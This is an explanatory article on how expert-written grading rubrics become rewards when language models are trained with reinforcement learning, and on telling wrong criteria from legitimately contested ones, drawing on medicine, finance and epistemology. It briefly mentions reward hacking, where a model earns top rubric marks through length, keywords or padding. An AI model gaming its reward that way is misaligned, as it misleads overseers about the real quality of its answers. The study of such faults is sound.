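# Wrong and legitimately contested criteria in expert grading rubrics used to train AI

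## How does an expert's grading criterion become a reward?

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on questions that have no single checkable answer. A short program can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem by comparing its final number with the correct one, but no such program can check whether a reply to a worried patient is good advice or a memo on a contract dispute is sound. AI developers therefore pay doctors, lawyers and other specialists to list what a good answer contains, and train the model to satisfy the list. Some items on these lists are wrong, and others take one side of a question on which competent specialists still disagree. Training applies the same arithmetic to every item, and that arithmetic largely determines how much a bad item matters.

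A rubric is a list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "rubric" to educational measurement. Each criterion is a statement with points attached, which an answer either meets or does not meet. A language model called the judge processes the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. Software combines these verdicts and the points into one number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy, the model being trained, to write answers that earn a higher reward.

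### Who writes the criteria

According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruitment platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI labs to teach and grade models, and a civil rights attorney can earn $400 an hour doing this. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data company Surge AI organizes the work. One expert drafts the task and a reference answer, then uses that answer to write the criteria. A second expert reviews the criteria, and a senior reviewer steps in where the two disagree. Each finished rubric has 10 to 40 criteria.

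Surge's rubric writers then test each criterion on the judge. The writer grades the reference answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. When one criterion asked a poem to avoid alliteration, the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration, so the writer rewrote the criterion to define what counts. This is a good test of whether the judge applies the criterion as its writer meant it, but it can't show that the writer was right. The writers also put the expected facts into factual criteria, so that the judge checks the answer against them instead of recalling them. That makes verdicts more consistent, but a wrong fact in the criterion becomes the standard.

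### Scoring an answer: HealthBench

The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how models handle health conversations. It has 5,000 conversations and, by Mehta and colleagues' count, 48,562 criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between -10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) quote one positive and one negative criterion in *Does the Citation Matter?*: a response earns 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose". In the 3,474 conversations they graded, the median rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described something to avoid.

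Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" are reused across many, and 3,671 conversations have at least one that awards points. A mistake in a consensus criterion could therefore be repeated hundreds of times instead of affecting only one conversation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians who applied these 34 criteria to the same answers disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion, not necessarily about the criterion itself.

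The score is a fraction:

score = (points of all criteria met, with negative points subtracting) / (total of the positive points)

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give a case that shows how it works. A clinician writes that a hemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment with clotting factor, and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. The rubric has four criteria:

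- telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two: +10
- failing to direct the clinician to emergency help: -10
- mentioning fluid resuscitation: +7
- giving a specific dose of clotting factor: +8

The assistant under test mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call for help. It earned 7 points and lost 10, so it scored -3 out of a possible 25, or -0.12. Accounts differ on how negative scores are then handled. The procedure in Ravichandran and colleagues raises them to zero, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps a single conversation's negative score and then averages over conversations.

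The first two criteria also express nearly the same opinion. An answer that opens with a call for help gains 10 points and avoids losing 10, a difference of 20 on a scale whose maximum is 25. The opinion is surely right here, but a doubtful one can also affect the score by more than the points listed beside a single criterion.

HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its judge. On a sample of 3,000 verdicts, Agnoli and colleagues found that the model agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (a macro-F1 score of 0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement).

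### From a score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained) writes an answer, a grader assigns it a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. Over many thousands of rounds, the policy shifts toward whatever the reward favors. A grading scheme is enough to train on because the policy doesn't need to be shown a perfect answer.

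*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubric scores to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Language models wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers, with 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. In the version closest to HealthBench, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and those about pitfalls 0.9. The pitfall criteria were worded positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so no points were negative. The reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

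A second version, in which the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10, did slightly better. On HealthBench, it beat training on a judge's mark without a rubric by up to a relative 31%. The most relevant experiment used HealthBench's own rubrics, which physicians wrote. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 of its conversations and tested on 1,000 others. Training on the physicians' criteria gave a score of 34.8%, against 23.9% for a judge's mark without a rubric and 35.9% for model-written rubrics based on reference answers. So experts' criteria work as rewards. When the judge gives a single overall mark, however, no criterion has a fixed share of the reward, so the calculations below apply only where software adds up the points.

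Both versions used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt: 64 in DeepSeekMath, 16 in Rubrics as Rewards, and 8 in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). The judge scores all of them, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation

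The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, and a larger advantage produces a larger change. Advantages depend only on how the answers compare within the group, so if all the answers earn 0.9, or all earn 0.2, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Every word of an answer gets the same advantage, because the algorithm has no record of which sentence earned the points.

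Dividing by the standard deviation cancels some differences between reward formulas. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), for instance, gives credit for every fault an answer avoids and divides by the total of all points, ignoring their signs. The hemophilia answer would then earn 7 out of 35, or 0.20, where HealthBench's fraction gives -0.12. But for answers to the same prompt, the two formulas differ only by a shift and a change of scale, and GRPO removes both. GRPO can't undo the effect of raising negative scores to zero, which gives a bad answer and a terrible one the same reward.

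### Eight answers and one disputed criterion

Suppose a rubric has 30 points, 5 of them for a criterion that some competent experts would reject. The policy writes eight answers. All eight meet every other criterion, and four also meet the disputed one.

Those four answers score 30/30, or 1.00, and the other four score 25/30, or 0.83. The mean is 0.917 and every score is 0.083 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.083. The advantages are therefore +1 for the first four and -1 for the others.

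A cautious developer might cut the disputed criterion to 1 point. The total falls to 26 and the rewards become 1.00 and 0.96. Each reward is now only 0.019 from the mean, but the standard deviation is also 0.019, so the advantages are still +1 and -1.

| Points on the disputed criterion | Rewards | Advantages with the division | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 30 | 1.00 and 0.83 | +1 and -1 | +0.083 and -0.083 |
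| 1 of 26 | 1.00 and 0.96 | +1 and -1 | +0.019 and -0.019 |

If the answers' scores differ on only one criterion and a share p of the answers meets it, those answers get an advantage of √((1-p)/p) and the rest get -√(p/(1-p)). These advantages depend on how common the behavior already is, not on how many points the criterion is worth. If one answer in eight meets the criterion, that answer gets +2.65 and the other seven get -0.38 each. The rarer the behavior that satisfies a doubtful criterion, the more strongly training reinforces each answer that shows it.

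Some programs compute the standard deviation by a slightly different convention, a choice *OR Else* (2026) mentions, which gives advantages of about 0.94 instead of 1. Most programs also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this would matter only if the disputed criterion carried a very small share of the points.

Some developers leave the division out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this in a variant called Dr. GRPO, arguing that the division gives extra weight to questions whose rewards barely vary. *What Broke & Why* (2026) raises the same objection about groups that split seven to one. Without the division, cutting the disputed criterion from 5 points to 1 lowers the advantages from about 0.083 to 0.019, as the developer wanted.

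The points also matter while the policy is still learning to meet other criteria. Suppose that, under the same rubric, half the answers miss a sound criterion worth 10 points. Of the eight answers, two meet both criteria, two meet only the sound one, two meet only the disputed one, and two meet neither. With the division in place, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, -0.45 and -1.34, respectively. An answer that meets only the sound criterion still has a positive advantage. Meeting the disputed criterion adds 0.89 to an answer's advantage, compared with 2 before, and cutting that criterion to 1 point reduces the gain to 0.20. Sound criteria therefore limit the effect of a bad one, but only while the answers still differ on them.

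That protection weakens as training succeeds. Once a capable policy meets every sound criterion on a prompt, only the disputed one determines the update. *EvoRubric* (2026) makes a similar point about selecting criteria, noting that a valid criterion may stop being informative once every answer satisfies it, while one that still separates the answers may encode an unsupported requirement. In a study of scriptwriting, *RARE* (2026) tracked the original criteria through training and found that a growing share had at some point given all eight sampled answers full credit, with the steepest rise late in training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of groups in which every answer got exactly the same reward. It was 27 to 32% for the first 800 training steps and reached 44% at step 1,000. The rubrics in that study came from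 a model, not experts, and equal rewards can also mean that the answers are all alike or that the rubric is too coarse to tell them apart.

Some training methods discard a group of answers to the same prompt if all of them earn the same reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) notes that DAPO does this. The filter saves computation, but it also keeps a prompt in the training data when its answers differ only on a disputed criterion, and drops a prompt with a faultless rubric once all the policy's answers satisfy it.

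It is harder to say how often real training reaches this point, and models still often miss criteria in long expert rubrics. In June 2026, the best model on Surge's public benchmark met every criterion on only 40.4% of tasks. The eight-answer case is best read as the end state each prompt moves toward, which some prompts reach early in training and others may never reach.

### A faulty criterion is not a judge error

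A reward can also be wrong because the judge misread the answer, though a better judge makes fewer of these errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts on medical answers with those of a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini differed from the panel's majority on about 17% of criteria, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on about 8%. On a rubric of 12 criteria, that would be roughly two doubtful verdicts per answer for GPT-4o-mini and one for GPT-OSS-120B.

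Making the judge more accurate does not fix a faulty criterion. Suppose a criterion awards points for a drug dose that has since proved too high. A judge that marks an answer giving the lower, correct dose as "not met" has applied the criterion correctly, but the reward is still wrong. A more accurate judge would only repeat the mistake more consistently. Comparing judges will not expose it, because they can all agree on the verdict. Finding it takes someone who knows the medicine and is willing to question the criterion.

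## What makes a criterion wrong, and what makes it legitimately contested?

When an expert questions a criterion, it may be mistaken, or it may only be that other good experts would have written a different one. Researchers who study labeled data drew a similar distinction before rubrics became common in training. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and to give a reason for each label. They use the term "human label variation" for cases where people choose different labels for valid reasons, and they count a label as an error if its reason is invalid.

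In one example, a text mentions that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". This doesn't contradict the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5, because the lowest price doesn't show what the highest price is. One annotator nonetheless labeled it a contradiction because the text gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5. Two of the other three annotators accepted this reason, but the annotator who wrote it rejected it on a second look. The dataset counts the label as an error, although half the annotators endorsed it.

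*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) applies the same distinction to the human preference data that developers use to train language models. Its examples of invalid reasons include carelessness and misunderstood instructions.

### From labels to criteria

A label answers a question that someone else has asked. A criterion goes further, because it decides which other answers gain or lose points. The reasons behind it therefore have to support a claim about the task: that a good answer does what the criterion rewards. This gives two definitions:

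- A criterion is wrong if no informed and competent expert would defend it once shown the relevant facts and reasons.
- A criterion is contested if it takes one side where competent experts, knowing the same facts and reasons, still hold different positions.

Defending a criterion means giving reasons for it that survive expert scrutiny. Habit isn't enough, and neither is approval from an expert who hasn't seen the study that refutes it. Whether a criterion can be defended doesn't depend on how many people support it. Checking the source can refute a view that most of a profession holds, and a view held by a small minority can withstand every known objection. A lone dissenter makes a criterion contested only if the dissenter's reasons also survive scrutiny.

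A criterion is wrong if the position it rewards is indefensible. It is contested if that position is defensible but the criterion withholds points from another defensible position. Experts don't have to defend withholding those points, and few would. A doctor who prefers one of two accepted treatments, for example, will usually admit that the other is acceptable too. If experts had to defend the exclusion as well, nearly every contested criterion would count as wrong. A criterion that rewards an answer for mentioning that guidelines differ doesn't reward one position over another, so it isn't contested even though its subject is.

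### Restaurant profit and load cycles

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearly wrong criterion in an expert's rubric for a question about the restaurant chain Shake Shack. The question specified changes to several expenses, including head-office administration and the cost of preparing new restaurants to open. The expert's rubric included both changes when calculating restaurant-level profit, which excludes those costs. If administrative costs rise by $2 million, operating profit falls by $2 million but restaurant-level profit stays the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed the error against the company's annual report. An analyst might reasonably prefer another measure of profit, but a restaurant-level profit figure that includes these costs is wrong.

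Three analysts later compared this rubric with one that AI agents had written, without being told which was which. Two pointed out the error and chose the agents' rubric. The third preferred the expert's rubric for how it distributed points, and didn't comment on the figures. The analysts split two to one, but no one had given a reason for the faulty figure.

The contested case comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing AI models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reviewed its physics questions and found one that uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a part to the number of load cycles it survives before failing from fatigue. The solver must choose a maximum number of cycles. The answer key uses ten million (10⁷), but one million (10⁶) is an equally standard choice.

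The choice of cycle count changes the result. Under Basquin's law, stress is proportional to the number of cycles raised to a small negative power. If the exponent is -0.1, a plausible value for a metal, the stress at 10⁶ cycles is 10^0.1, or about 1.26, times the stress at 10⁷. A solver who picks 10⁶ and calculates correctly could therefore differ from the answer key by 26%. Yeadon and colleagues dropped the question from their study. A criterion that required 10⁷ would have the same problem as the answer key.

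This dispute is mild, since an engineer who uses one convention needn't think the other is mistaken. Other disputes are sharper. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a clinical rubric whose three criteria all restate one side of a dispute about how to manage a condition. An answer that used the diagnostic criteria to argue for the other side scored 0.00.

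### What a taxonomy of rubric faults covers

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric faults into nine kinds. The list comes from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models.

| Fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Nothing anchors words such as "clear" or "appropriate" |
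| Ungrounded verification | The grader must check a fact but has no expected value, source or procedure |
| Non-atomic | One item bundles several requirements, with no partial credit |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something the task asks for |
| Rigid | An item is stricter or narrower than the task |
| Redundant | Two or more items reward the same thing |
| Hackable | An answer can earn top marks through length, keywords or padding |
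| Misaligned | An item grades the wrong objective or embeds incorrect assumptions |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items can make up for failing the main requirement |

The load-cycle key fits "rigid", which the annotation rules define to include false precision where several reasonable alternatives would satisfy the task. The rules use "incorrect embedded assumptions" only for a criterion that assumes a context the task doesn't give, such as a jurisdiction or an audience, so that fault doesn't cover the Shake Shack error. None of the nine faults is specifically about a false fact. A criterion that requires the wrong drug dose can be precise, relevant and properly weighted, so a reviewer who works through the whole list could still pass it.

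The measurements that accompany the taxonomy have a similar gap. In many of them, a language model simulates a panel of experts who judge whether each criterion is essential or relevant to the task. A criterion that specifies a dose could be judged essential even if the dose is wrong.

Aich and colleagues also deliberately damaged good rubrics and trained a classifier to identify the fault from 17 measurements. It was right 75% of the time, and one of its two main confusions was between misaligned and rigid criteria. This is weak evidence that wrong and contested criteria would be hard to separate automatically, because the "rigid" criteria in the experiment required things like an exact phrase or format, not a position that professionals dispute.

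### Four problems that are easy to confuse with these

New evidence can make a sound criterion outdated. Lee and colleagues point out that company filings and market events change which figures are correct, so a finance rubric has to set a cutoff date for the information an answer may use. A criterion can stay right indefinitely if it asks for a company's debt at the end of 2024 rather than its "current" debt. An outdated criterion is wrong even though its writer made no mistake, and a reviewer who finds one has reason to check others of the same age. Other criteria are wrong from the day they are written. One expert rubric for a question about Tesla, for example, appears to have listed a third-quarter sales figure as the fourth-quarter one, which gives a reviewer reason to check the same writer's other figures. In medicine, criteria often become outdated gradually. While evidence against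 a treatment builds up, competent doctors may disagree about whether it is strong enough, so a criterion can be sound at first, then contested, and finally wrong.

A context-dependent criterion is right in some settings and wrong in others, and the task doesn't specify which setting applies. Suppose a criterion gives three years as the deadline for suing over an injury. That may be correct in one state and wrong in the next, even if lawyers from both states agree about both laws. Similar cases arise in finance because institutions have different compliance rules and different definitions of material risk. A reviewer can supply the missing fact, such as the state, and see whether the disagreement ends. The load-cycle question is different because no fact about the world makes 10⁷ more standard than 10⁶. Its author could end the disagreement by adding "assume 10⁷ cycles", but that would be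 an instruction rather than a missing fact.

Missing context may account for more disagreement than real medical uncertainty does. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* compared cases that doctors had sorted by the kind of uncertainty involved. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, almost the same as the 13.2% in cases with no uncertainty. These disagreements were about answers, not criteria, so the result doesn't apply directly, but it is still a reason to look for a missing fact before calling a criterion contested.

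Experts who agree about the subject may still grade the same answer differently if the criterion is vague. Aich and colleagues give the example of awarding 10 points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed". *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement that clearer instructions can resolve, which includes disagreement caused by vagueness, from disagreement that comes from the task itself, as when people must draw on their own beliefs. In *Autorubric* (2026), disagreement reached 27.9% on criteria that asked for critical analysis, such as an assessment of strengths and limitations, against 21.5% overall, though this comparison doesn't establish that rewording would help. Rewording can also expose a dispute that the vague wording hid. Doctors who all accept "recommends appropriate treatment" may disagree once the criterion names the treatment.

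Finally, a sound criterion can carry too many points. In another of Aich and colleagues' examples, a memo must recommend whether to freeze a project. The rubric gives 5 points for the correct filename and 1 point for the right recommendation. Both criteria are valid, but a memo with the wrong recommendation can still score well. Of the 48 expert-written rubrics that Aich and colleagues could score, ten gave more weight overall to criteria that a panel of five expert roles, all played by GPT-5.5, rated as less essential. This result therefore compares the experts' weights with a model's ratings of importance.

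Weights can also be contested. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, analysts proposed two reasonable ways to grade a calculation. One wanted most of the points to go to the final result, because credit for each step rewards answers that stop before they are useful. Another wanted credit for each step, so that one mistake wouldn't lose the points for correct steps.

### Is expert agreement the only test?

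In practice, rubric makers often rely on agreement. For the legal and financial rubrics in *PRBench* (2025), an independent expert marks each finished criterion "agree" or "disagree". A skeptic could argue that nothing better is available, because another expert would have to decide whether a reason survives scrutiny. On this view, the definitions still depend on a vote, even though they use the word "defend".

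Expert judgment is unavoidable, but it matters what the experts are asked. An "agree" without reasons could come from an expert who checked the figure, overlooked it, or had a different jurisdiction in mind. Asking for reasons separates these cases and often leads to something anyone can check, like the annual report that settled the Shake Shack question.

The objection is stronger where no such document exists. Experts can then only assess one another's reasons, and a confident majority may dismiss a sound minority. An entire field can also share an undiscovered mistake, and a criterion based on it will pass every review. Any judgment that a criterion is sound or contested therefore depends on what is known at the time.

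### Does every question have one right answer?

Another objection is that "contested" only means "not yet known". Either a treatment saves more lives than its rival or it doesn't, so one group of experts must be wrong, even if nobody can yet tell which.

Philosophers have long debated a closely related question, whether the same evidence can support more than one rational belief. Defenders of uniqueness hold that, for any body of evidence and any claim, there is at most one rational attitude to take. Permissivists think that some evidence allows more than one. Greco and Hedden, in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, describe permissivism as the view that rationality gives people some leeway, so two rational people with the same evidence can disagree.

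The philosopher Roger White gives a leading argument for uniqueness. If the evidence allowed a person either to believe a claim or to reject it, something unrelated to the claim's truth would determine which the person did. The person could even switch back and forth at will. Parisien's *Constrained Permissivism* illustrates the worry with an imaginary pill that lowers someone's confidence from 0.7 to 0.4 without changing the evidence. If both levels were rational, there would seem to be no reason to refuse the pill, a conclusion that is hard to accept.

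Jackson and LaFore, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, set out the reply that evidence supports a belief only relative to a person's standards, such as how much that person cares about gaining true beliefs compared with avoiding false ones. On this view, a person's evidence and standards together may allow only one attitude, so that person can't switch at will. Someone with different but equally reasonable standards can still reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

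They also point to science, where current evidence often fails to settle a question that has a definite answer. Paleobiologists disagree about whether the plates and spikes of *Stegosaurus* helped it control its temperature, defend itself or recognize others of its kind. Researchers who share the same evidence reasonably favor different theories.

Parisien, a surgeon, finds the same situation in the clinic. If a 60-year-old smoker with diabetes breaks a shinbone in a high-speed crash, a surgeon estimating the chance that the bone will heal has to decide which past patients to compare with this one. A broader group supplies more data but resembles the patient less closely, and no rule determines the best compromise. Two careful surgeons can therefore arrive at different estimates, even though the bone will either heal or not. A defender of uniqueness can answer that one comparison group is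 correct even if nobody can identify it. Parisien replies that if nobody's reasons can lead them to the correct answer, its existence can't show that either surgeon was irrational. This is a strong point about grading, where someone has to apply the standard, though it doesn't prove uniqueness false.

The definition of a contested criterion doesn't depend on which side of this debate is right. Even if uniqueness is true and one group of experts has misjudged the evidence, a criterion that takes a side rewards a guess as long as nobody can tell which group is wrong. The debate matters more for what an ideal answer looks like. If uniqueness is true, disagreement among equally well-informed experts gives each of them reason to be less confident, and an answer that firmly takes either side may be overconfident. If permissivism is true, a firm and well-argued answer on either side can be fully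 rational.

Some disputes would also outlast complete knowledge of the facts, because they concern what people should value.

### Splitting facts from values

A single criterion can combine a factual claim with a value judgment. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which examines why judge models give different verdicts, quotes a criterion that requires an answer to say plainly that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow "should not be overridden". The answer being graded concluded that overriding the refusal could be justified to save the child's mother.

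The criterion is one sentence, but the case for it has several parts:

- Medical facts: how dangerous the donation is for the child, and how much it would improve the mother's chances compared with another donor or treatment. Evidence can show that a claim about either is wrong.
- Law: whether a parent or court may authorize the donation against the child's wishes. This depends on the place and probably on the child's age, so a criterion about it is context-dependent.
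- Values: how much the child's refusal should count against the mother's life. Two people can agree on every medical and legal fact and still disagree about this.

However, not every value judgment is contested. Hardly anyone who had thought about the case would defend the view that the child's refusal deserves no consideration, and a criterion that rewarded that view would be wrong.

An expert could therefore replace the original criterion with three: the answer accurately describes the risks to the child, it recognizes that the law varies, and it treats the refusal as a serious reason against going ahead. Only the question of whether anyone may override the refusal would remain contested, and the reviewer could deal with that separately.

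The split isn't always this clean, because some ordinary words express both a fact and a value. A doctor who calls the donation "safe" has estimated a risk and judged it small enough to accept.

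## When is variation in medical practice legitimate?

Doctors often treat similar patients differently. Researchers have studied this since the 1930s, when Alison Glover found that tonsillectomy rates varied among English and Welsh school districts. A 2015 government report found a 6.5-fold difference in children's tonsillectomy rates between parts of Australia, according to *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy*.

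Some of this variation is legitimate because patients have different illnesses and want different things, but some comes from mistakes or unexamined habits. The experts who write rubrics trained at particular hospitals, so they can turn a local habit into a criterion applied to every answer. Medical researchers have developed ways to tell legitimate variation from the rest, and these also help in judging criteria.

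### How care differs between neighboring towns

In the 1960s John Wennberg, a doctor trained in epidemiology, began directing a federal program to bring medical advances to northern New England. *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* (Bronner and Goodman, 2022) describes how Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn grouped Vermont's towns into 13 areas by the hospital their residents used most. They then compared the areas using hospital records, surveys and insurance claims.

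Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973), who had expected to find places with too little care, found that neighboring areas with similar populations differed widely in hospital admissions, operations and spending per person. Age-adjusted death rates were no lower where people received more care. In *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, they took the differences as a sign of considerable uncertainty about which services worked and how much of them people needed.

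Practice also differed between leading hospitals. Wennberg (2002), in *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery*, compared Boston with New Haven, two cities with similar populations and prestigious teaching hospitals. The overall rate of surgery was nearly the same in both, but people in New Haven were more than twice as likely to have heart bypass surgery, while people in Boston were twice as likely to have surgery on the carotid arteries in the neck. Specialists from the two cities could therefore write quite different criteria for the same patient, each reflecting local practice.

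In Maine, Wennberg's group worked with local doctors to find out why surgery rates differed so much between communities. The doctors held two theories about when to operate on an enlarged prostate. Some operated early to prevent worse trouble later, while others operated to relieve symptoms and tried to avoid surgery that a patient might never need. Like the bone marrow case, this dispute involves both facts and values. Research can show whether early surgery prevents later harm, but how much discomfort justifies an operation depends on the patient.

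### Effective, preference-sensitive and supply-sensitive care

Wennberg later divided care into three categories because variation has different causes and remedies in each. *Supply-Sensitive Care*, a brief from his research group, the Dartmouth Atlas Project, identifies the typical problem in each.

| Category | Definition | Example | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective care | Studies have proved the benefit, and patients face no major trade-off | Beta-blockers (drugs that slow the heart) after a heart attack | Underuse |
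| Preference-sensitive care | Doctors accept two or more options, and the patient's preferences should decide | Removing the lump or the whole breast in early breast cancer | Misuse |
| Supply-sensitive care | The local supply of doctors and hospital beds largely determines how often patients get it | Repeat visits, tests and hospital stays for chronic illness | Overuse |

In effective care, nearly every eligible patient should get the treatment, so variation means some patients are missing out. Wennberg compared 37 regions that contained the country's most highly rated heart hospitals and found that the share of ideal candidates who left the hospital with a beta-blocker after a heart attack ranged from 83% in the best region to less than 40% in the worst. No respectable school of thought explains that gap, so a criterion that requires effective care can be sound even if many doctors fail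 to provide it.

Any list of treatments in this category should be dated, however, because new evidence can change it. The REDUCE-AMI trial (2024) found no clear benefit from beta-blockers for heart attack patients whose hearts still pumped normally, so a criterion that requires beta-blockers may no longer be sound for some patients, although it was once sound for all of Wennberg's candidates.

Preference-sensitive care is where variation can be legitimate, but only if it follows what patients want, and often it doesn't. Wennberg reports that doctors' opinions tend to dominate the choice, and that patients who get help understanding their options choose differently from those who get the usual care. Two regions can therefore have different mastectomy rates because their doctors hold different opinions, even though mastectomy and the alternative operation are both acceptable. A rubric criterion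 that requires one of the operations is wrong for the same reason, because it puts the expert's preference in place of the patient's.

Supply-sensitive care is harder to recognize from inside a clinic. Doctors tend to fill their appointments, so doubling the number of cardiologists roughly halves the time between a patient's visits. Patients in some regions had fewer than four specialist consultations in their last six months of life, while patients in others had 23. Doctors rarely defend either figure, because medical textbooks and journals hardly discuss how often such visits should happen. An expert from a well-supplied region could easily write "recommends follow-up with a cardiologist every three months" without knowing that the interval reflects how many cardiologists work nearby. Disagreement about that criterion would make it legitimately contested only if someone could give a medical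 reason for the interval.

Doctors' beliefs also vary without good reason. In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues gave patients and doctors hypothetical cases, then linked their responses to spending by Medicare, the US insurance program for older people. Doctors' beliefs about treatment explained the most regional variation in spending, while patients' preferences explained little of it. According to Harvard Magazine's *“Cowboy Doctors” and Health Costs*, beliefs without clinical support could account for as much as 35% of Medicare's spending on end-of-life care and 12% of its total spending. So even if many practicing doctors sincerely believe a position, that is weak evidence that it is defensible.

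### When do experts honestly disagree?

Doctors who run clinical trials need a stricter account of disagreement. A randomized trial assigns patients to treatment A or B by chance. If a doctor already thinks B is better, assigning someone to A looks like knowingly giving worse care. Research ethics therefore requires equipoise, genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better.

The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman thought that most people understood this requirement so strictly that it would make trials nearly impossible. On this reading, the evidence for A and B must balance exactly. Freedman (1987) calls this theoretical equipoise in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*. One early result or even a hunch would upset the balance, often before the first patient had enrolled.

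Freedman instead proposed clinical equipoise, which exists when expert clinicians have an honest, professional disagreement about which treatment is better. A doctor can strongly prefer treatment B and still take part in the trial if they recognize that responsible and competent colleagues prefer treatment A. Equipoise ends when the evidence is so strong that no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favor A.

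This distinction is nearly the same as the one between a contested criterion and a wrong one. It also implies that an expert's confidence in a criterion can't show that it is uncontested, since an expert may be certain of B while equally good colleagues favor A.

Freedman sets no minimum number of experts who must disagree, a problem courts have also faced when judging minority opinions in malpractice cases. He also gives a preference ethical weight only if it rests on evidence "publicly presented and convincing to the clinical community". This requirement makes sense for a committee deciding whether a trial may begin, but it would exclude a lone doctor whose sound evidence the profession has so far ignored. That doctor's position could still be defensible under the definitions used here.

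Clinical equipoise also applies best to disputes that a trial could settle. Even if researchers knew exactly how two breast cancer operations compared on every outcome, different women could still reasonably choose different ones. Guideline writers have a separate way to mark such choices.

### What strong and conditional recommendations mean

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system that panels of guideline writers use to rate evidence and recommendations. For each important outcome, such as death or stroke, the panel rates its certainty about the treatment's effect from high to very low. Flawed studies, conflicting results and imprecise estimates lower the rating, while a very large effect can raise it. The panel then marks its recommendation as strong or weak. Many panels prefer "conditional" to "weak", partly because readers confuse a weak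 recommendation with weak evidence.

*GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes strong from conditional recommendations by what informed people would choose. A panel makes a strong recommendation if it believes that all or almost all of them would accept the treatment. One example is folate before and during pregnancy, which is cheap, prevents severe birth defects and has no proven adverse effects. A panel makes a conditional recommendation if it thinks most people would accept the treatment but a substantial number would not. For instance, most women with early breast cancer would choose chemotherapy in addition to their main treatment, but some would decide that a small chance of living longer isn't worth the side effects.

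The certainty of evidence and the strength of a recommendation usually go together. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) says panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. But a recommendation can be weak even when certainty is high. In an example from the GRADE handbook, the kidney transplant drug tacrolimus protects the new kidney better than cyclosporine but causes more diabetes. Better evidence about both effects wouldn't settle which one matters more to a patient. A recommendation can also be strong when certainty is low. Only low-quality evidence supports giving plasma or vitamin K to a patient who is bleeding into the brain while taking the blood thinner warfarin, but a panel may still strongly recommend it because the patient could die without it.

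Andrews and colleagues also discuss which recommendations can serve as measures of the quality of care, which is almost the same question as which criteria a rubric may reward. They consider strong recommendations candidates, but conditional ones only if the measure is whether doctors properly informed patients and helped them decide according to their own values. GRADE's handbook gives the same advice, and *Reporting standards for guideline-based performance measures* also treats conditional recommendations as unsuitable for schemes that hold doctors to account, such as pay for performance.

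Applied to rubrics, the rule would work like this:

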